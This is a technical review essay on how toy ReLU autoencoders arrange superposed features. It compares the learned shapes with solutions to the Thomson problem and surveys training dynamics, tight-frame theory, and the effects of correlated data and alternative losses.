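Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work from an early draft, using their own code. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the experiment with identical features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality "with very little fuss", and Spencer Becker-Kahn found a consistent picture in very small models. Other replications published with the paper, including Tom McGrath's, covered different experiments. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024) is a later notebook intended to replicate every plot. The clustering of D_i is therefore well supported, but the published comments don't include the angles inside the shapes, which are needed to test Coulomb's law against its rivals.

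In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, reported that the geometric structure often looked cleaner when more features shared the same space, especially at high sparsity. Training for longer also seemed to help. They called for more investigation.

### Scoring the analogy

Every shape on the list solves the Thomson problem for some number of charges, but most of them solve many other problems too:

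| D_i | Shape | Thomson solution for | Other energies with the same solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ | regular tetrahedron | 4 charges on a sphere | any convex repulsion |
| ⅔ | equilateral triangle | 3 charges on a sphere or circle | any convex repulsion |
| ½ | antipodal pair | 2 charges | any convex repulsion |
| ⅖ | regular pentagon | 5 charges on a circle | any completely monotonic repulsion |
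| ⅜ | square antiprism | 8 charges on a sphere | every Riesz energy above s = −2, and Tammes |

The square antiprism is the analogy's best result, since few people would have guessed it in place of the cube. But the antiprism also beats the cube under the autoencoder's own energy. At length 1 and zero bias, the ReLU energy is 2.67 dropped-feature units for the cube and 2.04 for the best antiprism. With the best common cutoff, the benefit is 7.44 for the cube and 7.65 for the antiprism. The antiprism therefore supports the general idea that features repel one another, but provides almost no evidence about Coulomb's law.

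The pentagon matches the Thomson problem's prediction only if the charges are confined to a circle. Five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, so predicting the pentagon requires knowing beforehand that the model will place these five features in a plane.

Coulomb's law favours triangles over antipodal pairs, whereas the autoencoder's loss for sparse data slightly favours the pairs. Coulomb's law better describes what the models learned than the global minimum of the loss does, although the triangle is a local minimum of the loss where training can settle.

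The points for a triangular bipyramid lie at D_i = ⅔ and ½, not at the ⅗ that each of its five features would have if they shared the three dimensions equally. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the bipyramid into a triangle and an antipodal pair in orthogonal subspaces, so the triangle's three features have ⅔ and the pair's two have ½. A pentagonal bipyramid likewise has five features at ⅖ and two at ½, where equal shares would give 3/7.

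The definition of D_i gives ⅔ and ½ for the features of an exact bipyramid too, so ⅗ was never a prediction for a single feature. The split between ⅔ and ½ is therefore not evidence for or against bipyramids. In 30 dimensions every triangle is orthogonal to every antipodal pair, and nothing links a particular triangle to a particular pair, so "triangles and pairs" fully describes the result.

Some of the missing shapes matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues list no line at ¼, the value for features arranged as an icosahedron. Twelve charges form this shape, which is a universal optimum, and with an adjusted bias it had the largest one-active benefit of the solid shapes compared earlier. The list also has no line at ⅓ or 2/7, the values for the hexagon and heptagon, although both shapes beat the pentagon in the one-active limit. It also omits ⅘, the value for five features forming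 a regular simplex in four dimensions.

The analogy also does not predict the size of the blocks. A model with 30 hidden dimensions corresponds to charges on a sphere in 30 dimensions, where up to 31 charges would form one large simplex. Elhage and colleagues suggested that solutions in many dimensions might often be products of solutions in one, two and three. This is plausible for charges. Ten square antiprisms in orthogonal subspaces hold 80 charges with a Coulomb energy of 2,233.22, while any arrangement of 40 opposite pairs has a slightly higher energy of at least 2,233.29. But this comparison does not establish the best arrangement of 80 charges or explain why an autoencoder would build the same blocks.

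### What full use of the dimensions implies

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the D_i of all the features add up to about m when they are packed efficiently. Fred Zhang explained why in a comment published with the paper.

Take any direction x in the hidden space and project every feature onto it. Feature i contributes the share

(w_i · x)² / Σ_j (w_j · x)²

of the total squared projection. The largest share that feature i can reach, over all choices of x, is its leverage score ℓ_i, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. D_i is the share at one particular x, the feature's own direction, so D_i can never exceed ℓ_i. The leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions that the features span. To see this, let F = WWᵀ. If the features span the hidden space, ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i, and the sum over all features is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m.

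The total can fall short when features are close together. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane each have D_i = 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, so the total is 1.6. Their leverage scores total 2. Each feature scores 1 because it is the only one with a nonzero projection onto the line perpendicular to the other. Zhang argues that this gap closes when the features are well spread out.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the D_i sum to m if and only if the features with nonzero length fall into groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, with each group forming a tight frame in its own subspace.

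Ivanov and colleagues reached the same structure in February 2026 through the eigenvectors of F, the directions that F stretches without turning. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i)

and dividing by w_iᵀFw_i turns this into D_i ≤ ℓ_i. The two sides are equal only if w_i is an eigenvector of F. If the total reaches m, every feature must reach its own limit, so every feature is an eigenvector. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, which separates the groups. Within a group, F multiplies every vector by the same number λ, and this is the definition of a tight frame. It also follows that D_i = ‖w_i‖²/λ, so within a group a feature's share of the dimensions is proportional to its squared length.

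All of this is proved assuming that the total leverage is exactly m, and the evidence for that assumption is experimental. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 features, using 32 hidden sizes from 16 to 512, 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and two runs of each combination. The total stayed close to m throughout and fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues also show that if the total is within 1 percent of m, features that miss their own limit by 10 percent or more hold at most a tenth of the total leverage.

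Random directions also give a total close to m when features greatly outnumber dimensions. If the directions have equal length, their average squared overlap is 1/m, so their D_i add up to roughly nm/(n + m − 1). For 1,024 features, this is 98.6 percent of m when m = 16 but only 67 percent when m = 512, so the runs with large hidden spaces provide most of the evidence.

The theorem narrows the possible shapes but still leaves a great many. For example, three features in a plane reach the full total of 2 as an equilateral triangle, but also as an antipodal pair with a third feature at right angles. The theorem also doesn't explain why features form small blocks. Fifteen orthogonal triangles all have λ = 3/2, so they belong to the same eigenspace, and the theorem implies only that their 45 features form a tight frame in 30 dimensions. An even spread of 45 features with no triangles fits that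 description equally well.

Ivanov and colleagues give a way to identify a shape from its symmetries, but it requires the matrix of overlaps, by which point the shape is already known. They acknowledge that knowing eight vectors form a tight frame in three dimensions is not enough to distinguish a square antiprism from a cube. To choose between them, they cite the original experiment and the Thomson problem. Their argument about training doesn't distinguish the two shapes either, because they show only that gradient descent does not rotate the eigenspaces of symmetric tight frames, and a cube is symmetric enough for this to apply to it.

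For the antiprism, minimising the energy also gives a total slightly below the full one assumed. An antiprism is a tight frame only if neighbouring corners of a square have an overlap of exactly ⅓. Coulomb's law gives an overlap of 0.314, which lowers D_i from 0.375 to 0.374. The autoencoder's one-active loss with an adjusted bias gives about 0.27, which lowers D_i to 0.368. Measuring the points near the ⅜ line accurately could therefore help to show which energy shaped them.

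### Why the blocks are small

The one-active loss favours large blocks once the bias can adjust, so small blocks must be explained by inputs with several active features, which are the norm in these experiments. With n = 400 features, an average of n(1−S) are active, which is 40 at a density of 10 percent, 20 at 5 percent and 4 at 1 percent. At 5 percent, only about one input in 39 million has exactly one active feature. Even in the sparsest runs of Ivanov and colleagues, inputs had ten active features on average, and only about one in 2,850 had exactly one.

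Because the blocks are orthogonal, most of this activity doesn't interfere with any given feature. At a density of 5 percent, a pentagon has exactly one active feature 9.5 times as often as it has two, so the one-active loss describes the block reasonably well, though it describes the whole model poorly.

Small blocks can also make most of their overlap negative, and the ReLU removes negative overlap from inactive outputs. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps of one feature with the other four add up to 1.5, and only an eighth of this comes from positive overlaps. If 75 features instead spread evenly over all 30 dimensions, the squared overlaps still add up to 1.5 per feature, but they come from 74 overlaps, each about 0.14 in size. As in the argument for the simplex, a feature's overlaps with all the others must add up to at least −1 on average. At most about 40 of the 74 can then be negative,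 so at least 45 percent of the squared overlap is positive.

This puts a price on spreading out. Even a tight frame of N directions of length 1 has a total squared overlap of N(N − m)/m, the minimum that Shi and colleagues derive. If positive and negative overlaps contribute equally, the ReLU removes half, and at zero bias the one-active benefit is

N − N(N − m)/(2m)

The total benefit of a spread-out code is largest at N = 1.5m, where it equals 1.125m dropped-feature units, or 1.125 per dimension, compared with 2 for antipodal pairs. This assumes that every feature vector has length 1. With the best common length, the benefit per dimension becomes 2N/(N + m), which is 1.86 for 400 features in 30 dimensions and stays below 2 however many features the model stores. Interference does more harm when inputs have more active features, because it then also distorts the outputs that should be active.

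A negative bias changes this picture, but only while few of the stored features are active together. Guo, Liu and Gore's noise approximation makes it possible to estimate where the change happens. For directions of length 1, the variance of the interference on an output is roughly

(N/m − 1)(1−S)/3

The table compares pairs, pentagons and a spread-out code as ways of using 30 dimensions when 400 features are available. It gives the reduction in loss per dimension, compared with a model that stores nothing and outputs each feature's average, in units of (1−S)/3, the expected loss from one dropped feature whose output is zero. The pairs have length 1 and no bias, while the pentagons and the spread-out code have lengths and biases chosen to minimise the loss. The spread-out code also stores whatever number of features works best, and its figures are rough.

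| Density 1−S | Average number active | Antipodal pairs | Pentagons | Spread-out code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.9 | about 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.9 | 2.1 | about 2.4 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | about 4 |

When each feature is active 10 percent of the time, typical interference in a spread-out code with 100 stored features is 0.28, compared with an average active value of 0.5. A bias large enough to remove that noise also removes much of the signal. At 2 percent, the model can store 300 features with slightly less noise, and the spread-out code is clearly better.

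Small blocks are therefore the best of these options at densities of about 10 percent or more. Pairs and pentagons nearly tie at 20 percent, which also fits the long plateau at ½, since pairs should do about as well as the alternatives in denser data.

Scherlis and colleagues offer a reason for small blocks that does not depend on density. In one large block, D_i fixes the relative length of every feature, whereas lengths can be set independently for each separate block. A model that mixes pairs with pentagons could benefit from this, because a pentagon needs a bias and feature lengths that match it, while a pair needs neither. They present this as a likely explanation but did not test it.

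Below a density of about 5 percent, the estimate favours the spread-out code, so any small blocks in sparser runs are probably not the arrangement with the lowest loss. Henighan and Olah observed that clean shapes at high sparsity depend on the number of competing features and the length of training. This also suggests that the outcome at high sparsity depends on how training proceeds as well as on which arrangement is best.

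## Which arrangement training reaches

Charges released on a sphere move to lower their total energy until no small movement lowers it further. That arrangement is a local minimum, which may not have the least energy overall. Training an autoencoder can also end at a local minimum, because gradient descent changes the weights and biases in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. To predict what a network learns, we therefore need to know the best arrangement, the other minima, and how easily training gets stuck in them.

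### How many resting places charges have

Amore, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem*, searched for every local minimum of up to 150 charges. They found 153 minima for 112 charges and 8,356 for 147. Between 100 and 150 charges, the count roughly follows

0.00017 e^(0.1206N)

which doubles with about every six charges added. For 400 charges the formula gives about 10¹⁷ minima, far too many to list. Even the smaller counts are probably too low, since an earlier search had found only 60 minima for 112 charges.

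The range of energies that these minima cover grows only in proportion to N, so the gaps between their energies shrink exponentially. For 104 charges, two minima with different arrangements have energies of about 4,823.13 that differ by less than a millionth. In one, twelve charges have five neighbours each and the rest have six. In the other, thirteen have five, one has seven and the rest have six.

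The global minimum can be easy to find even when there are many minima. When Amore and colleagues started 150 charges from a million random arrangements, they reached the two lowest minima very often but missed about half of the known minima. They consider the global minimum relatively easy to reach at these sizes. *Exploring the energy landscape of the logarithmic potential* (2025) reports the same exponential growth in the number of minima for a logarithmic repulsion, and notes that some configurations may be very difficult to reach.

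With thousands of charges, searching from random starting arrangements takes too much computation. In *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles*, Amore and Wales (2026) instead start from a good arrangement and change the number of charges, N. They add a charge in a gap or remove one that contributes a lot of energy, let the rest settle, and repeat this up and down a range of N. For 4,352 charges, they lowered the best published energy from 9,311,276.3 to 9,311,273.0, and they were still finding improvements at some sizes when they wrote the paper.

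Amore and Wales also note that systems of charges have fewer local minima than atomic clusters of similar size because the Coulomb interaction is long-range. When only one feature is active, the autoencoder's energy acts only between directions less than 90 degrees apart, so its landscape could well have more local minima.

On a circle, Coulomb energy is strictly convex in the gaps between neighbouring charges, so the regular polygon is the only minimum. Six charges will therefore always settle into a regular hexagon, but six features in a plane may not.

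### The polygons as minima of the loss

In the one-active loss that Chen and colleagues derived, a stored feature with squared length a and a bias b between −a and 0 costs, in dropped-feature units,

(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a

at its own output. Another feature whose dot product with it is p adds (p + b)³/p if p is greater than −b, and nothing otherwise. Setting a = 1 − b gives the cutoff energy used earlier.

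With two hidden dimensions, this loss has critical points at regular polygons with four to eight corners. For each polygon with more than four corners, the table gives the best length and bias, the total loss, and the total the cutoff formula gives. Each feature left out of the polygon adds at most 1 to the total. Dividing the total by 3n gives the average loss.

| Polygon | Length | Bias | Cost | Cost from cutoff formula | Local learning coefficient |
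|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 | 0.26 | 7 |
| hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 | 0.92 | 8.5 |
| heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 | 1.79 | 10 |
| octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 | 2.80 | 11.5 |

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how sharp a minimum of the loss is. Near a minimum, the volume of weight and bias settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases. A flatter minimum therefore has a smaller λ. At an ordinary minimum, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

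A polygon in the table with k corners has 3k − 1 of those directions, because each corner has two weights and a bias, and rotating the whole polygon changes nothing. This gives λ = (3k − 1)/2. A feature outside the polygon adds nothing to λ if its bias is negative and its weights are small, because small changes to them don't affect any output.

The square has no single coefficient because its neighbouring features are at exactly 90 degrees, where the ReLU switches on, and the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues obtain coefficients from 4 to 5.5 for four features.

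All four polygons in the table are local minima, even when the model has more features than the polygon has corners. With six features, gradient descent can stop at a pentagon with one feature dropped, because no small change to the weights and biases lowers the loss, even though the hexagon has a lower loss.

### What happened in training

To see which critical points training passes through, Chen and colleagues trained models with six features on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. They started each run near a square arrangement, with a little random noise, hoping to see several stages. The loss often stayed on a plateau for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the critical points they had calculated. Most of the 30 random seeds produced no sudden drop.

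The plateaus are easier to follow by sorting the six features into three states. A stored feature has a direction of its own. An averaged feature has length zero and a bias of 1/12, its average value, and costs 0.875 units. A silent feature has a bias so negative that its output is always zero, and costs 1 unit. In these terms, the sequences that Chen and colleagues report are:

| Stored | Averaged | Silent | Total cost |
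|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 4.88 → 4.00 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 4.75 → 3.88 → 3.00 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 3.75 → 2.88 → 2.00 |
| 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 → 0 | 2.75 → 1.88 → 1.24 → 1.11 |

In every step except the last one in the bottom row, an averaged feature becomes a stored one and the silent features stay silent. The number of features silent early on therefore largely determines how many the model finally stores. Three of the four sequences end with four or fewer stored features, although storing all six would give a loss of only 0.87 units.

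Silent features stay silent because gradient descent has no slope to follow. If a feature's output is zero for every input, changing its bias slightly leaves the output at zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to that bias is exactly zero. The same holds for its weights if they are also too small to affect the other outputs. Random batches don't change this, since the slope is zero for each example separately. The exceptional last step in the table must therefore have begun with a feature that still responded to some inputs.

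An averaged feature can become stored, but the loss rises at first. Suppose the feature grows to a small length r next to a regular polygon of k features, each with squared length a. Improvement in its own output lowers the loss by 2r², interference from the polygon's features adds kar²/2, and the positive bias adds r²/4. For a square, the first two terms cancel and the loss rises by only r²/4. For a pentagon, a is 1.37 and the loss rises by 1.67r².

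The new feature also disturbs the corners of the square, which have no negative bias to protect them. A rough calculation that includes this effect puts the barrier between the square and the pentagon at a few hundredths of a unit, low enough for the randomness of small batches to carry a run across. The barrier between the pentagon and the hexagon is several times higher. This fits the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who saw squares turn into pentagons but never pentagons into hexagons. They suggest that the second change may occur with a low probability per step.

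All these runs started close to a square, so they don't show how often a random start would lead directly to a hexagon. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from much more varied weights and again found plateaus at the calculated loss values.

### How the amount of data changes the preferred polygon

Another way to ask which polygon is preferred is to consider all possible weights at once. A Bayesian posterior gives each setting of the weights and biases a probability based on how well it fits the training examples and on a prior, here one that favours small values. A polygon can have a high total probability because it fits well or because many nearby settings fit almost equally well. For T training examples, Chen and colleagues compare polygons using the approximate formula

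F = TL + λ ln T + c

where L is the loss and c is the penalty from the prior. The polygon with the lowest F has the most probability. Since TL grows faster than λ ln T, flatness matters more when there is little data and the loss matters more when there is a lot.

With six features, moving from a pentagon to a hexagon lowers L by 0.02055, raises λ by 1.5 and raises c by about 2.75, because the hexagon needs longer directions and larger biases. The two arrangements have equal F at T ≈ 601. Chen and colleagues checked this by drawing samples from the posterior and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, many samples lay far from any known polygon, and the comparison became unreliable.

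The same formula rules out the octagon for eight features, whatever the amount of data, because a heptagon with one silent feature has a slightly lower loss, a lower λ and a smaller penalty from the prior.

In training, each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every such jump corresponds to a change in the posterior, which gives the new arrangement more probability than the old one once there is enough data. Their calculations support this for most of the jumps and are inconclusive for two. But a change in the posterior does not always appear in training. The posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, yet none of the training runs on 1,000 examples made that change.

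Even the method for sampling the posterior can get stuck. With 4,000 examples, most chains began near a pentagon with an averaged sixth feature and rarely left it, and only one reached the hexagon.

### Jumps in larger models

Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in a model with many equally important features, all of which ended up in antipodal pairs. They plotted each feature's dimensionality D_i throughout training. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places, and the loss dropped each time, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many small jumps like these.

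Runs can also reach the same shape by different routes. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent six features, split into two correlated groups, in three dimensions. Learning went through distinct stages, each with a different change in geometry. An octahedron was a strong attractor, and some runs passed through an antiprism on the way to it while others formed antipodal pairs directly.

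Two-dimensional models were much harder to train than three-dimensional ones. To get clean results, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a feature on a circle can reach a gap on the far side only by passing over other features or shrinking towards the centre, while on a sphere it can go around them. For a variant with a ReLU in the hidden layer and only five neurons, they trained 1,000 models per setting and showed the best.

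Choosing the best of many runs is a sensible way to look for the global minimum, but it gives little evidence about what a typical run learns. When Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of five features was active, they used the worse solutions to follow the losses of the pentagon and of two antipodal pairs past the point where those losses were equal. Each arrangement could remain a local minimum even where the other had lower loss.

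In the much larger models of Guo and colleagues, the final loss hardly depends on the starting point. They repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the differences in loss were too small to see in their plots. Training for longer didn't change the results either. The choice of minimum therefore affects the loss much less in these models than it does for six features in a plane. Different runs may still have found different arrangements, since even 104 charges can have different arrangements with almost identical energies.

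### Whether features relax like charges

The picture of charges settling into equilibrium fits training quite well once a model has a fixed set of stored features with nearly constant lengths and biases. At that stage, gradient descent pushes apart directions that interfere, and on average it lowers an energy that depends on the angles between them. Ivanov and colleagues argue that tight frames that use all the available dimensions are stable under training, which would help explain why regular shapes last once they form.

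Before that stage, training changes much more than the angles. Six charges on a circle have five independent angles between them, while six features in a plane have 17 independent quantities, because each feature also has a length and a bias. Changes in the biases also alter the energy function during training, whereas Coulomb's law stays the same as the charges move.

The number of points is also fixed for charges but not for features. During training, a feature can grow from the centre of the sphere to its surface, shrink back, or become inactive and stop changing. In the runs with six features, most of the fall in the loss came from features joining the polygon. Solving the Thomson problem for six charges couldn't predict those runs, because it assumes that all six are already on the sphere.

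## When features attract: changes in the data, the activation function or the loss

Independent features repel each other because an active feature disturbs the outputs of its neighbours, and the loss penalises each disturbance. Changing the data, the activation function or the loss changes which disturbances are penalised. In several published experiments, such changes made features move closer together or stop affecting each other.

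### Features that are always or never active together

Elhage and colleagues linked features in two ways. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, though each takes its own random value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

In models trained on two anticorrelated pairs of features with two hidden dimensions, the members of each pair took opposite directions. Four independent features would also form a square, but here the data determine which features sit at opposite corners. Opposite features interfere only when both are active, which never happens within a pair. If the two pairs are at right angles, the model can therefore reproduce every possible input exactly.

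With two correlated pairs, the members of each pair took perpendicular directions. In a square, this puts features from different pairs at opposite corners, where they interfere only when both pairs are active. Placing partners opposite each other would cause the same interference whenever either pair was active. The expected loss from interference is therefore 1−S times as large, or one twentieth as large if each pair is active 5 percent of the time. The octahedron that Elhage and colleagues found for two correlated sets of three features follows the same rule, since its opposite corners hold features from different sets. In a larger model with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were again orthogonal or nearly orthogonal.

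Three correlated pairs don't all fit at right angles in a plane, so the models arranged the six features as a hexagon with partners side by side. According to Elhage and colleagues, correlated features take orthogonal directions if possible, otherwise directions as close together as possible, and merge into one only if neither arrangement works.

A calculation for a single pair gives the same order. The table shows the loss each time both features are active, in dropped-feature units and without a bias:

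| Angle | Loss at length 1 | Loss at the best common length |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.875 |

When the feature vectors have length 1, identical directions are the worst choice, because each output receives the other feature's value as well as its own. If their squared length is ½ instead, identical directions give the merged solution described earlier for two features in one dimension. Opposite directions cancel part of the signal, and changing the length recovers little of it.

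The force between such features acts like a spring that rests at 90 degrees, pushing them apart at smaller angles and pulling them together at larger ones. Independent features with one active at a time exert no force on each other beyond a right angle. In the hexagon, interference between pairs can also partly cancel. A feature may lie 60 degrees from one member of the neighbouring pair and 120 degrees from the other, so it receives +½ of one value and −½ of the other. At length 1 and zero bias, the average squared error on that output is a quarter of what a single active feature at 60 degrees would cause.

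The pairs merge when features are active more often. Elhage and colleagues saw no merged pairs when 1−S, the probability that a feature is active, was below about 0.05, one between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. In denser data, the solution approached principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

A sphere problem with labelled points still describes part of this behaviour. The energy of a pair depends on which two features it contains as well as on the angle between them. Unequal importance or sparsity among features also makes the points differ, which stretches the shapes they form.

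### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Correlations in real text are much richer than in these small sets. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same ReLU autoencoder on text from Wikipedia. Each input has one entry for each of the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common ones such as prepositions. An entry is 1 if its word appears in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The training set has about 1.6 million inputs.

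Their main finding is that interference can help. Suppose that the inputs vary in only m independent ways, so that m numbers determine all the features. A linear model can then reproduce every input exactly, and the interference on output i is

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i

with values measured from their averages. The other features supply exactly the part of the signal that feature i's own direction leaves out. For twelve features spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, each squared length is 1/6. Each feature contributes one sixth of its own output, and the other eleven contribute the remaining five sixths.

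This solution also needs much smaller weights. Its squared lengths add up to m, which is 2 for the circle, while a model that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs a squared length of about 1 for every stored feature. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, therefore favours the circle.

The attraction is easiest to see for two features in a linear model. Let both have squared length a and correlation ρ, and let p be the dot product of their directions. In units of one feature's variance, the loss on each output is

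(1 − a)² − 2(1 − a)ρp + p²

The last term is the usual penalty on overlap, and the middle term rewards overlap between positively correlated features. For a given a, the best dot product is (1 − a)ρ. This is zero when the features have full length (a = 1), so they are orthogonal whatever their correlation. If weight decay or a shortage of dimensions shortens them, positively correlated features move closer together and negatively correlated ones move apart. With more than two features, the loss is no longer a sum over pairs, because the interference from two features on a third depends on how often those two occur together. PCA, rather than any packing of identical points, solves the linear version of this problem.

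To see when a ReLU model uses each strategy, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve artificial months. For each input, they picked a point on the circle of the year and made nearby months more likely to be active. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular pattern as a linear model. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each month had its own dimension.

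Twelve directions need at least six dimensions to avoid positive overlaps, so the model stopped arranging features in a circle as soon as it had six. This result comes from one artificial data set, and Prieto and colleagues say they don't have a complete mathematical account of when a model uses each arrangement.

On the Wikipedia data, a model with 200 hidden dimensions grouped related words into clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

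The model uses both strategies for "Christmas". When it is the only active word, its output is about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raise the output, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out samples that contain "Christmas". When the related words appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias keep its output low.

The circle of months is not flat, however. A three-dimensional plot by Prieto and colleagues shows it undulating along a third axis. A separate linear decoder also recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and two coordinates could encode twelve words that accurately only if the words varied in just two ways. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters, so a word can have a sensible position without the model storing it well.

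The months form a circle because the calendar is cyclic. If the correlation between two months depends only on the time between them, the main axes of the data are waves around the year. The two waves with a single peak, a cosine and a sine, put month k at the point (cos 30k°, sin 30k°). Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this symmetry produces circles in word-embedding models, which assign each word a vector based on the words it occurs with. The geometry survived at moderate dimension even when they removed every sentence containing two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the analysis to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

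Twelve charges on a circle would form the same regular polygon, so the shape alone is not evidence of repulsion. The order differs, because the charges have the same energy in all 19,958,400 distinct orders around the circle, while the correlations produce calendar order.

Circles can also appear without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair at most once. Its representations still contained a circle, because the network used the sine and cosine of an angle to do the addition.

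### Squares in place of the ReLU

Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a square and also changed the task. Their model outputs a single number, ‖Wx‖² + b, which should match Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss with the best bias is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has k = 3. The first sum penalizes errors in each feature's own coefficient, and the second penalizes interference.

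Their measure of capacity, C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², is the feature dimensionality D_i in another form. The interference term equals 2 Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴ (1/C_i − 1), so the loss depends only on the features' lengths and capacities. Arrangements with different shapes therefore have the same loss if their features have the same lengths and capacities.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that sharing dimensions can pay only if k is above 3. For equally important features, a short comparison gives the same threshold. Let A be the weight on a feature's own error and B the weight on each squared dot product, and set every v_i to 1. Storing m of N features at right angles and dropping the rest costs A(N − m). Storing all N as a tight frame with the best common length costs

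A(N − m) · BN / (Am + B(N − m))

which is lower exactly when A is greater than B. In the quadratic model A = k − 1 and B = 2, so the threshold is k = 3. In the ordinary linear autoencoder A = B, and this is why superposition never helped there. If a feature is active with probability q and its active values are uniform and symmetric around zero, then k = 1.8/q, so sharing pays whenever the feature is active less than 60 percent of the time.

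The force is the same as in the linear autoencoder, so it selects tight frames but no particular shape. When all features are equally important, antipodal pairs are as good as one large block in which all the features overlap, so nothing keeps the features in pairs.

When features differ in importance, a large block has an advantage because it can divide its dimensions among them in any proportion. The best capacity for a feature rises with its importance, up to a full dimension. In a small block, the capacities must add up to a whole number of dimensions. For example, three features with ideal shares of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 fill two dimensions exactly, but no smaller group of them adds up to a whole number. A large block also fixes the relative lengths of the features, but these are the lengths that the quadratic loss favours.

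Adding the outputs together before computing the loss could matter as much as the choice of activation function in making the small shapes disappear. Scherlis and colleagues found similar behaviour in their single-output model with a square, a ReLU and a GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). With sparse data, capacity changed smoothly, without the wide plateau at ½ seen in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues.

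### Scoring only the active feature

Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, kept the model linear and changed the loss. Their model has 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Every training example has one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other features is present with probability p, with a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss is the squared error on the target's output alone.

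This loss leaves out the error that an active feature causes in the outputs of inactive features, which is the only source of repulsion in the one-active energy. It still includes the disturbance that other active features cause in the target. If p = 0, this disturbance vanishes and the loss depends only on the lengths and biases. The force between features is then zero at every angle, and even 100 identical directions can give zero loss.

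Roe and Goldstein's main experiment used p = 0.95. The bias can remove the average disturbance, leaving only its random variation. The target's variance is 0.083 and the variance of every other feature is about 0.0009, so in the notation above A is about 90 times B. Storing all 100 features as a tight frame lowers the loss to about 35 percent of the loss from always guessing the target's average. Storing two features and dropping the rest lowers it only to 98 percent.

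The force again depends on squared overlaps, so the loss doesn't require the features to be distinguishable. Fifty features along one axis and fifty along a perpendicular axis also form a tight frame and give the same loss. Roe and Goldstein tested distinguishability separately, by activating one feature at a time and checking whether its output was the largest. Of the 100 features, 31 passed. Features failed when a neighbouring direction was slightly longer. More than 50 passed when p was 0.

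Commenters objected that ignoring inactive outputs makes the task unrealistically easy, and the authors agreed that the experiment depends on scoring only the target. They had chosen this loss partly because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, uses only the probability assigned to the correct class. But that probability falls when the outputs for other classes rise, so cross-entropy penalizes the interference their loss ignores.

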